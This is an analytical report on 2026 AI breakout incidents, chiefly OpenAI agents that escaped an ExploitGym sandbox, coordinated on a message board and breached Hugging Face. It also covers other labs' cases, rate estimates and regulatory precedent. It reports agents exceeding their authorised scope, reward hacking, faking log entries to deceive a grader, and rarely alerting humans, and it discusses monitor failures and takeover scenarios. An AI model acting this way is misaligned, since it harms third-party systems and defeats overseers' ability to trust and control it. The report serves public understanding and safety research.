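# Should an AI Model's Breakout From a Test Environment Lead to Binding Safety Rules?

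## The 2026 breakouts and how the public learned of them

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, before it knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI acknowledged on July 21 that they were its own. Anthropic and Meta have also reported intrusions by their systems, and OpenAI has since found more. By July 23, the incident was stirring debate over whether AI needs stronger guardrails, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. At its sharpest, that debate is about binding rules, meaning legal requirements that a public authority or a court can enforce with penalties or orders.

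### What OpenAI was testing, and how

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time; statutes define the category by the computing power or money used to train the model. An agent is a model connected to tools so it can carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. In OpenAI's research environment, the tools included a command line, the Python programming language, a browser and a way to install software packages. Developers run such agents in a sandbox, a computing environment designed to isolate them from other systems and the internet. A breakout occurs when a model in training or under test reaches systems outside the environment its developer set for it.

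The July tests were capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do rather than what it will do for a customer. They used ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, the agent gets a piece of software with a known weakness and must use that weakness to attack the software and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI explains in its August 26 technical report on the incident that it runs ExploitGym without the filters that block dangerous cyber requests in its commercial products, because testers would learn little about a model's hacking ability if it refused to hack.

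During training, a model attempts tasks, receives a score, and shifts towards whatever scored well. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. OpenAI gives an example from the training of the models involved in July. It had asked an agent to recreate a software library without looking at the original. The agent found a way into the place where the original was stored, copied it, and submitted the copy. The grader rewarded the answer, so training strengthened the habit.

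### The warnings from May to early July

The route out of the sandbox was a server for software packages. Agents often need extra software, and OpenAI did not want them to download it from the open internet, so it ran an internal package server using JFrog's Artifactory software. Many sandboxes shared that server, which could make outside connections that the sandboxes could not.

On May 8 an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that referred to files on Google Drive. Its sandbox blocked the internet, which made the task impossible, though OpenAI had not intended that. The agent tried and failed to reach the internet through the package server, leaving a file on the server in the process. Four days later another agent, which lacked a protein database file, left a note on the server asking any agent that had the file to upload it. By May 13 other agents had found such notes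 and started writing their own, turning the server into a message board that nobody at OpenAI had set up. On May 26 agents exploited a flaw in the server to get internet access, relying in part on information from the board. An internal team noticed some of this around the same time.

A month later, on June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run obtained administrator credentials for the package server. The next day a security tool flagged scanning inside the research network. The responders traced it to the ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

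Agent traffic on the server continued for another week, until its volume knocked the server out late on July 4. On July 5 responders investigated the outage and found that an unknown party had taken administrator control. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By July 6 they had rebuilt the server and fixed some of its weak points, and OpenAI had told JFrog about the vulnerability. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7.

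OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for detection and response did not see the significance of the agents' communication with one another at the time, and concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. That concession is mild, given that people at OpenAI had seen the message board, the forbidden internet access and the takeover of the server before the tests resumed. They were apparently not the same people, and nobody seems to have put the observations together. OpenAI repaired the server and resumed testing without changing the behaviour of the models that had broken it.

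### The intrusion of July 8 to 13

The repair held for just under two days. According to OpenAI's log, agents reached a public web page at 00:06 Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) on July 8. Later that day, agents found a new way to leave messages on the rebuilt server and began using it as a message board again. On July 9, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machines that housed their sandboxes. The second tried to reach the internet, ran into OpenAI's network controls, and got around them through another previously unknown flaw in the package server. Agents also took over a test application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public, which gave them a machine outside OpenAI to work from.

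The earliest public descriptions of the escape differ from the one in the August report. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, described the models moving from machine to machine inside OpenAI's research network until they reached one with internet access. According to the August report, the models got out through the package server, and most of the movement between machines happened in a separate episode on July 19. The later account is probably more accurate because it rests on a longer investigation.

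On July 10 an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them to the message board. Early on July 11 an agent extracted confidential data from a Hugging Face server, including credentials for the company's production systems. At 16:07 UTC that day, another ran its own commands there. The agents had administrator-level access across several of Hugging Face's computing clusters less than 13 hours after they first ran code on a single server process. On July 12 and 13 they copied private data and source code before Hugging Face shut them out.

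The security writer Schneier (2026) quotes from Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The company recovered about 17,600 separate actions from July 9 to July 13, many of them encrypted, and used an openly available AI model to help decipher them.

### How many agents took part, and why

OpenAI let outside researchers examine the evidence. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, sent two people, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, sent one. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices between late July and mid-August and took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts of agent runs, including the models' written reasoning, and on a copy of the message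 board.

They found roughly 1,200 agents used the board between July 8 and July 13 and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, but without its usual filters.

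The first cause that both investigations give is that many of the test tasks could not be solved. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) have never been solved by any model, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The benchmark's designers put the share of impossible tasks higher, at 30 to 40%. Agents with an impossible task and a large budget of computing time looked for other ways to get a passing score, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to end up on the message board.

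Accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face in particular. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to the test, and Hugging Face's investigators read the evidence similarly. Wijk and colleagues give a different explanation. According to Redwood's summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the agents worked out within four hours how to produce the correct flag for any ExploitGym task. They held back because they had concluded from the published ExploitGym paper that the grader would read their transcripts and disqualify any flag obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of agents then spent days trying to fool this check, and they went into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how it worked. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have submitted their flags on the first evening and passed.

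The second reading has better evidence, since it comes from the agents' own messages and reasoning. It is also less comfortable, because it means the agents were working out how to deceive whoever checks the test, which goes beyond stealing the answers. Some developed a way to make their logs show one command while they ran another, and at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, contain such false entries. All the cases the researchers found were small trials aimed at the automated grader, not at human reviewers. The written reasoning also shows agents noting that the attack was outside their assignment and joining it anyway.

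Wijk and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their findings. OpenAI chose the dates under review. The agreed scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security damage went and whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, though the researchers state that, except where they flag it, nothing important to their conclusions was lost. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so the team relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse them, and could not rule out that it misled them. The researchers were also conscious, while drafting, that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, a pressure that any investigator who needs a company's permission will face. They write that this influenced some of their judgement calls, though they stand by their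 conclusions.

At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all of those that coordinated the intrusion. Hugging Face did not lock out the rest until the following day. The researchers could not explain why the agents stopped, but they suspect that some outside process ended the runs. If so, the attack lost most of its force through an event unrelated to any effort to stop it, and it might otherwise have become worse.

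### What the agents reached, and which safeguards were off

According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the server processes Hugging Face uses to handle datasets, took full control of at least one production machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and internal messaging. They also altered one private repository and submitted a draft change to its code, but the change never reached a release.

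The reported damage from this access was small. Hugging Face's first notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), said the company had found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. The company's later technical account, as summarised in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, lists five datasets as the only customer content that the agents accessed, all with apparent links to ExploitGym or a similar benchmark, CyberGym. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data. In two lesser intrusions, the agents took over a Modal customer's application and used the leaked password of a user of an unnamed storage service to store files.

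The tests lacked three protections that OpenAI's commercial products have: filters to block dangerous cyber activity, standing instructions telling the model to stay within bounds, and a second model that reviews risky actions before they run. OpenAI later found that with the instructions and software set-up that customers get, the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than 100-fold in some trials. It also found that the reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs the company checked. OpenAI claims that the monitoring it has now deployed, which reads a model's written reasoning as it works, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

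These are OpenAI's own preliminary results, obtained after the fact, and nobody outside the company has confirmed them. Even if they are accurate, they mostly concern customers. OpenAI left the filters off on purpose, and it will have to do so again whenever it wants to measure a model's full capabilities. In such a test, the sandbox and the people watching it are the main protection left. In July, the sandbox had a flaw, and the people watching had let the run continue after an earlier alarm.

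### Who found the link, and who told the public

Hugging Face was the first to go public, in a July 16 notice describing an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out from end to end. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was safe.

On July 19 a monitoring tool at OpenAI detected unusual activity around the package server. The activity came from a new episode, in which agents were taking over parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, and nothing about it indicated a link to Hugging Face. Staff began to stop the ExploitGym runs that evening. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of the credentials while responding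 to the attack, and that its investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's server and the same outside storage account. OpenAI made the connection public on July 21.

California gives a different account. The state Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI on November 16, alleges that OpenAI, by its own claim, became aware of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack, days later. An account from August falls between the two. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the software developer Willison (2026) examined OpenAI's August 5 talk at the Black Hat security conference and concluded that OpenAI found out it was responsible when it asked for the credentials to be cancelled and learned that they already had been.

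California's and OpenAI's accounts differ less than they seem to. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 20 because of something its own staff had found, but the facts that settled the matter came from Hugging Face. California omits the July 19 alert from the most quoted passage of its complaint. OpenAI writes in its report's opening summary that it determined the connection and informed Hugging Face, and leaves Hugging Face's contribution for a later chapter. On the point that matters most for regulation, both agree that nobody at OpenAI recognised the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, and that twelve days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the company's discovery of what they had done there.

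OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare and unexpected combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. California says it was entirely foreseeable, because OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it could have known was weak. The record of June 27 and July 5 supports California on this point, although no court has yet tested the state's allegations.

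### The other incidents

NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have both said they found their systems hacking into places where they should not have been. Anthropic's case is better documented. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reported that the breaches began in April, before the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic disclosed them on July 30, nine days after OpenAI's announcement. In September, Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case.

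The list of incidents involving OpenAI has also grown. California alleges attacks on a repository of widely used code, on informational websites and on foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information. IBTimes UK names the RubyGems code repository, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites, which appear to be the same targets. On September 20, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent in a training run escaped its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India (September 2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, traced that escape to a gap in network filtering. OpenAI detected it within minutes, according to California, but the run did not stop automatically and continued for two more hours until human reviewers stepped in.

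| Case | Date of event | Date of disclosure | Who found it | Cause | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models, three outside organisations | From April 2026 | July 30, 2026 | Anthropic | Misconfigured evaluations | Breaches at all three; a malicious software package ran on 15 systems |
| OpenAI agents, OpenAI's own research infrastructure | July 9 to 19, 2026 | August 5, 2026 | OpenAI, after an automated alert | Software flaws, and keys left over from earlier intrusions | Administrator control of a computing cluster; agents read 956 stored secrets |
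| OpenAI agents, RubyGems, Wikimedia and Australian government websites | No dates in IBTimes UK's account | By November 16, 2026 | OpenAI and outside parties | Agents went online during tests and misused shared services | Unauthorised access, as California alleges |
| OpenAI agent, outside chatbot | September 20, 2026 | By September 25, 2026 | OpenAI, within minutes | A gap in network filtering during a training run | Contact with the chatbot; no damage reported |
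| Meta systems | No date in NPR's account | By November 16, 2026 | Meta | Not explained by Meta in NPR's account | Entry into systems that were off limits |

The table includes several kinds of cases. In July OpenAI's agents defeated controls that were switched on. Anthropic attributes its breaches to errors in setting up the tests, which suggests that its models had less of a barrier to overcome, though the difference probably mattered little to the organisations affected. In some of OpenAI's training runs in May, agents did not escape but misused internet access they had through an approved channel, using leaked Hugging Face credentials to create a repository and set up a relay on Hugging Face's site. When testers in spring 2026 told Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to try to escape its sandbox, they were measuring an ability, and an escape on instruction is little evidence of what the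 model would do without one.

The habits that led to the July attack have appeared in more than one company's models. Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. They also cite an incident report from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, on unsanctioned behaviour during its cyber testing.

The total number of such events is unknown, and the best evidence that the public list is incomplete comes from OpenAI. The company told the California Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. By the time of the lawsuit, it had made 27 such incidents public, according to IBTimes UK's summary of the complaint. Depending on how OpenAI counted, a loss of control could be anything from a blocked attempt on an internal server to a successful attack like the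 one on Hugging Face, so the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. California says the company has refused to supply the details that would settle this. OpenAI told NPR that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has engaged constructively with the state.

OpenAI may be right that it is not unusual. After July it searched the records of millions of past runs for behaviour of this kind, and a company that searches harder will find more. A developer that reports many incidents may therefore be careless or diligent, and one that reports few may simply not have looked. The public cannot currently tell which is the case. It learned of the July attack because the victim noticed and published, and it learned the number 80 because a state attorney general had opened an investigation.

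## What a disclosed breakout shows about wider risk

Common Dreams, a progressive news site, observed that many news outlets described OpenAI's models in July as "going rogue". The phrase combines four claims. The narrowest is about ability, that the model could break out of its sandbox. The second is about tendency, that it did so without anyone prompting it. The third is that the model would break out during everyday work with the usual safeguards on. The fourth goes much further and says that the model could cause a catastrophe. People often defend one of these claims with evidence for another.

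### What the July evidence supports

One breakout is enough to prove that OpenAI's agents could find and exploit flaws in the package server that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker knew about. The agents used these flaws to reach the internet and then another company's production machines. However, their sandbox had a working connection to a server that could reach outside. Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos argues in IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox* that such tests belong in an environment with no internet link, and nobody knows how the agents would have fared in one. The agents also worked in large numbers. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of them in parallel, and that many ran for days. They judge that the agents on the message board together reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability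 probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time.

The evidence on tendency is also strong, at least for these models under these conditions. Each agent's instructions named the one weakness it should use and warned that other approaches would fail. The attack on Hugging Face was unprompted in the sense that no person told any agent to do it, but other agents did. Once an agent reached the message board, it received requests and assignments that it may have taken for instructions, and OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents in some settings.

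The July runs are only indirect evidence about ordinary use, because they differed from a customer's session in most of the ways that matter. They are even weaker evidence about catastrophe. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and they took credentials, code and test data. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, points out that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. That is true, but the risk depends on where people install such agents and what the agents can reach from there, and the ExploitGym runs didn't measure either.

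### Two readings of the agents' conduct

Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, believes the models understood that a breakout was unwanted and did it anyway. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, thinks a faulty reward and a weak sandbox explain the event. In July 22 remarks quoted by Common Dreams, she objected to the terms "rogue" and "loss of human control". She argued that people who use them mistake a badly designed score for autonomy, when the system was doing a task its developer had set. She told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure" and that this one was never truly sealed because it was linked to a package service. Khlaaf used to audit high-risk systems such as those in nuclear plants, which often have no physical connection to the internet.

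Much of the record supports Khlaaf. OpenAI had assigned hacking tasks, including some that no model could complete, and had switched off the filters that normally stop a model from hacking. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* lists the nature of the test, the missing guardrails and a possibly botched environment as mitigating factors. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told IT Brew that OpenAI had perhaps been "a little sloppy with their evals". Gold's *What went wrong* cites Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, who says that models weigh the consequences of their actions only if they have been trained to. A system trained only to come up with $10 million by the end of the day would have no reason to rule out breaking into a bank vault.

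The choice of target is harder to explain this way. Wijk and colleagues checked between 10 and 30 transcripts for signs that agents knew they were doing something unintended. They found strong evidence that agents often wrote that they were, and no case of an agent concluding that the attack on Hugging Face was part of its task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one agent wrote. Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

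A few agents set limits on what they would do and kept to them. One declined to take part. Another proposed on the message board that it email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. A third agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get into a system, and the email was never sent. Since agents could apply that rule to an email, ignorance of the rules is a poor explanation for the attack on the servers. In the full set of about 1,300 transcripts, the researchers found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

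Tests by the UK AI Security Institute provide similar evidence from outside OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat 12.6% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview 7.8%, according to the blogger thezvi's summary in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*. In at least half of its attempts, Sol had noticed the constraint it was breaking.

All of this relies on the reasoning that models write down as they work, which may leave out part of what drives their actions. The July investigation also used a small sample, and GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. Still, the transcripts show that agents could see the relevant limit and rarely changed what they did because of it. Whether this counts as "understanding" is partly a philosophical question, but Ladish's practical point holds either way.

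Training records weaken the idea that the hacking assignment was to blame. In May, agents working on a spreadsheet and looking for a missing protein file were already probing the package server. OpenAI also describes a training task in which an agent had to publish a post with a particular time stamp on a mock social media site that offered no way to set one. The agent searched its surroundings, found that its browser had far more control over the machine than it needed, and used that control to change the time. Nobody had asked for hacking in any of these tasks. But the scoring system rewarded the time-stamp trick, and OpenAI found that this kind of probing increased during one of the training runs behind its research model. This is an example of Khlaaf's faulty reward producing the disposition that Ladish describes.

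The two readings are more compatible than the public argument suggests, but they imply different remedies. A better sandbox should end the problem if the sandbox was the main cause, but if the models have acquired a habit, it will only contain that habit for as long as the sandbox holds. Comparing different models in equally leaky environments is one way to separate the two explanations. Tech Trenches' *How Four AI Labs Breached Nine Real Companies*, an article on a software developer's blog, describes tests in which Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, although the machines were online. In four runs, Claude took credentials from a real company, recognised that the system was real, and continued. An unreleased Anthropic model broke into a real application, worked out that it was real, and stopped by itself. Google says its Gemini model stopped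 in all three of its own cases.

*Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?* (O'Brien, 2026) attributes the recent breakouts to "evaluation flaws, not rogue models". Those flaws explain how the models got out, but not why some carried on and others stopped.

### Do tests predict behaviour in use?

OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its commercial products, which vary in strength, would have detected the July activity. It says its filters would have flagged the agents' output in ExploitGym as unsafe. But the agents were assigned to hack, so a filter that detects hacking would have flagged their output whether or not any of them left its sandbox. Such a flag is much weaker evidence of how the filters would handle an agent that starts with a spreadsheet and turns to hacking along the way.

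The 100-fold fall in attacks on outside infrastructure under customers' settings is more relevant, but the baseline was the sparse instructions OpenAI gives research models. OpenAI writes that the tendency "can drop" this far, which sounds more like a best result than an average.

No outsider has checked these claims, and Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI says the security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings of its investigation, but this is not an independent test of the product.

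The closest thing to a comparison is a secondhand account of another developer's models. Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails*, reports that Anthropic found its Claude models attempting sandbox escapes in up to 32% of scenarios in a November study, and that explicit guardrails cut the attempts by 68 to 96%. If that summary is accurate, guardrails reduced attempts by a factor of 3 to 25, which is a large effect but well short of a factor of 100.

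Even a hundredfold reduction in attacks has to be weighed against how widely agents are used. If agents attacked outside systems in 1 of every 1,000 runs under test conditions, a hundredfold reduction would leave 1 in 100,000, or ten attacks in every million customer runs. The real rate is probably lower, since few customers give an agent an impossible hacking task and let it run for days, but nobody has published a figure.

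Another reason tests can exaggerate the danger is that a model may treat them as a game. Before Anthropic's Mythos 5 published a malicious software package during its test, it reasoned that doing so would be unacceptable if the internet were real, but then decided that it was in a simulation, as Anthropic had told it. A model that believed the stakes were real might have held back. Tests can also make a model look safer than it is. The July agents adapted their behavior to a grader they imagined was reading their transcripts, and a model that adapts to what it thinks an examiner can see may behave worse when it believes nobody is looking.

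Some evidence comes from actual use. On July 20, the day before it admitted the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI disclosed problems with a model its own staff had been using. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* (2026) identifies it as the model that had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI had trained it to keep working for long periods without giving up, and when it hit the limits of its sandbox, it tried to escape. An OpenAI employee told Booth that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. In a more minor case, the developer behind Tech Trenches found that his coding agent uploaded changes without being told to, even though he had written a rule in capitals forbidding it.

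These cases are small, and the coding agent already had permission to upload. They support the claim that models sometimes overstep a limit during real work, especially when it keeps them from finishing a task, but they are far from showing that a customer's agent would attack another company for three days.

### What one incident says about the rate

Much of the dispute is about how often breakouts happen, and a single incident is poor evidence of that. Suppose a laboratory makes 10,000 test runs, each with the same small chance, p, of a breakout, independent of the others. The chance of at least one breakout is then 1 − (1 − p)^10,000.

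| True rate of breakouts | Chance of at least one in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Almost 100% |

News of a breakout is therefore almost certain if the rate is 1 in 1,000 and fairly likely if it is 1 in 10,000. Because the news is only about 1.6 times as likely at the higher rate, someone who thought the two rates equally likely beforehand should now put only about 61% on the higher one. But the news is more than 60 times as likely at a rate of 1 in 10,000 as at one in a million. An incident like July's is therefore strong evidence against the belief that breakouts practically never happen, but weak evidence about whether they are occasional or common.

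A complete count of breakouts would be much stronger evidence of how often they happen than a single disclosed case. If the laboratory searched all 10,000 runs and found exactly one breakout, that result would be about 800 times as likely at a rate of 1 in 10,000 as at a rate of 1 in 1,000, because the higher rate would produce about ten breakouts on average.

The July incident provides no such count, and its runs were not independent. An agent that found a way out could share it with hundreds of others on the message board, so dividing the 700 attackers by the tens of thousands of runs does not give a useful breakout rate. At the same average rate, linked runs produce fewer but larger incidents than independent runs.

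The UK AI Security Institute found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of its security tests, or about 8%. If the runs were independent, the usual margin of error puts the underlying rate for tests of that kind between roughly 4 and 15%. Agents in the institute's tests had created fake online personas to gain improper access to real people and companies, according to Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026).

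The 8% rate is well measured, but it applies only to those tests. The institute was testing hacking skills, so the tasks called for an attack from the start. "Unsanctioned action" is a much wider category than "breakout". The agents could evidently reach real people online, which a sealed sandbox would have prevented. The institute also chose the tasks to probe for danger, so the 122 runs are not a sample of what customers ask for. Multiplying 8% by the number of customer sessions would therefore produce an alarming number, but not a meaningful estimate of unsanctioned actions in customer use.

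The measured rate depends heavily on what one counts, as Anthropic's figures show. Thezvi's *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* reports that Anthropic searched 141,006 past evaluation runs and found three intrusions into real companies. One intrusion spanned four runs, so the rate is between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50,000, depending on whether one counts intrusions or the runs involved. That is thousands of times lower than the British institute's rate, but the two don't conflict, because Anthropic counted successful break-ins at real companies across a far larger and more mixed set of tests.

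### What laboratories look for, publish and time

Anthropic ran that search only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it, although its earliest known cases dated from April. Laboratories choose where to look for such cases and find few elsewhere. The July agents ran on OpenAI's system for models under evaluation. The employee who spoke to Booth said the company did not monitor that system by default, although it carefully monitored its internal coding agents, which ran separately.

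Laboratories also decide what to publish. Google confirmed its three May cases only on September 18, after the *Wall Street Journal* had asked about them. According to Tech Trenches, Google said it had notified the companies concerned and the federal authorities, and had not published partly because the model stopped. That reason is defensible, but withholding such cases keeps the public from learning that a model behaved comparatively well, and that it got in at all. Before OpenAI's technical report appeared, Reuters learned from unnamed sources that an agent had left notes explaining how to get free of the company's internal constraints, and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. The Reuters account, quoted in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, also says that Reuters could not establish a link to the July attack.

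The resulting public record can overstate the risk. Companies publish striking failures without saying how many runs were uneventful. One disclosure also prompts the next, so events spread over several months looked like a sudden wave in July and August. Some of the cases also share a cause. Tech Trenches traces the Anthropic cases, a separate OpenAI case disclosed on August 4 and the Meta case to tests run by one contractor, Irregular, whose set-up mistakenly gave the models internet access. Announcements from three companies are weaker evidence of a general problem when they stem from the same mistake.

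The record can also understate the risk, and here the gaps are probably larger. It omits breakouts that nobody detected, breakouts that a company detected but did not disclose, and most blocked attempts. By the time California sued, OpenAI had published 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it had counted. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what the models can do. If so, the share of events that go undetected is likely to grow. James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, told the Harvard Gazette that OpenAI and Anthropic deserve credit for publishing, since they could easily have kept quiet, but that outsiders still cannot tell whether the companies left anything out.

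Some people suspect that laboratories publicize how dangerous their models are for their own gain. Thezvi reports that many still consider the incident a marketing stunt, but finds that theory senseless. The victim reported the attack to the police before anyone knew whose agents were responsible, which is hard to reconcile with a stunt.

One documented breakout is enough to show that a model can break out, even if others go undisclosed. Selective disclosure mainly makes estimates of how often breakouts happen less reliable. Whether a legal duty to report would correct those estimates depends on how the law defines an incident.

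### Was July a warning shot?

A warning shot is an event with limited harm that people take as evidence of a much larger danger. Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, in Common Dreams, and Steven Adler, a former head of product safety at OpenAI, in his comments to Gold, both called the July attack a warning shot. The label fits if the event's cause would also operate in a more dangerous setting, the conditions that triggered it are likely to return, and the harm stayed small for reasons that may not hold next time.

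The July attack does fairly well on all of these. It was caused partly by training that rewarded persistence and shortcuts, and developers will keep training for persistence because OpenAI regards it as crucial to useful AI. Impossible tasks will also recur, because OpenAI says that at the scale of its training runs it is difficult to make sure every problem can be solved as intended. The harm stayed small mainly because the agents had a small goal. One agent held back on ethical grounds from deleting or rebooting Hugging Face's machines, but it kept using stolen credentials. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the deception-testing company Apollo Research, asked Booth what to expect of much more powerful models if developers cannot contain this one.

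The July attack is therefore a warning of more break-ins, probably by more capable agents. Seeing it as a warning of catastrophe takes several more steps, which Cotra (2026) sets out in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Cotra was one of the three outside investigators but writes in a personal capacity. She expects that within about six months agents will be able to sustain a hidden operation inside an AI company. Such an operation could draw in newer models and weaken the company's monitoring. As staff hand over more of the work, it could come to control the development of later systems, which governments and armed forces might by then depend on. She writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the July attack feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover.

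Cotra's judgement carries weight because she read the evidence, but "more than halfway" is an impression that she doesn't support with a measurement. The July agents reached only the edge of her first step. By her own account, they were not trying very hard to be sneaky, and they aimed their deceptions at an automated grader. She thinks this may be the last clear warning, since later agents could cover their tracks better and companies could paper over the problem. She may be right, but the claim is hard to test because, if it is true, the evidence will be missing.

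Knowing how far the agents would have gone would help most in judging the wider risk. METR says an independent investigation of an incident like this should establish, among other things, whether the agents would have done something more severe under other circumstances, which training runs produced the behaviour, and whether the developer's fixes address the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The terms of the July investigation left out all three. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) calls the new details scary and the limits of the investigation terrifying. Finding out whether the agents would have gone further would require a controlled test of the same research model with more at stake. OpenAI stopped running that model on July 25, and the outside investigators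 were never able to query it.

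## How past accidents and near misses led to regulation

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, rare and harmful event that pushes a problem up the public agenda. The term comes from John Kingdon, who argued that policy changes when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and a favourable political moment come together. Thomas Birkland has done much of the later research, and his *After Disaster* compares the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents.

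He gives three reasons why such events help people who want change, according to a summary Mowl wrote for a university course. More attention to an issue produces more negative judgements of current policy. Groups that benefit from current policy have less time than usual to present the event in a favourable light. The event also brings new people into the campaign for change. The July breakout fits the second reason, since Hugging Face published its account of the attack five days before OpenAI accepted responsibility.

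Focusing-event theory is mainly about attention, which may or may not lead to a law. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most focusing events change which issues dominate a policy field, but that groups often try to contain an issue after an event as well as to expand it. The four American cases below all ended in some new rule or programme, but only one ended in an act of Congress.

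### The sulfanilamide deaths and the 1938 drug law

By 1937 a bill to replace the weak Food and Drugs Act of 1906 had been before Congress for four years. That summer the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began making a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug that patients had taken safely as tablets and powder to treat infections. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The law did not require toxicity tests, and the company checked only the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell. More than 100 people in 15 states died, many of them children with sore throats (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*).

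By October 11, the American Medical Association had received reports of deaths from doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) heard about the deaths three days later from a doctor in New York. By the time its inspectors arrived, the company had telegraphed more than 1,000 salesmen, druggists and doctors to ask for the product back, without mentioning that it could kill. The FDA insisted on a second, stronger message and assigned nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to the search. They and local officials recovered all but about 6 of the 240 gallons.

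The FDA could seize the product only because Massengill had called it an "elixir". The name implied that the liquid contained alcohol, which it did not, so the agency could charge the company with misbranding. Ballentine writes that if the company had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal power to recover it.

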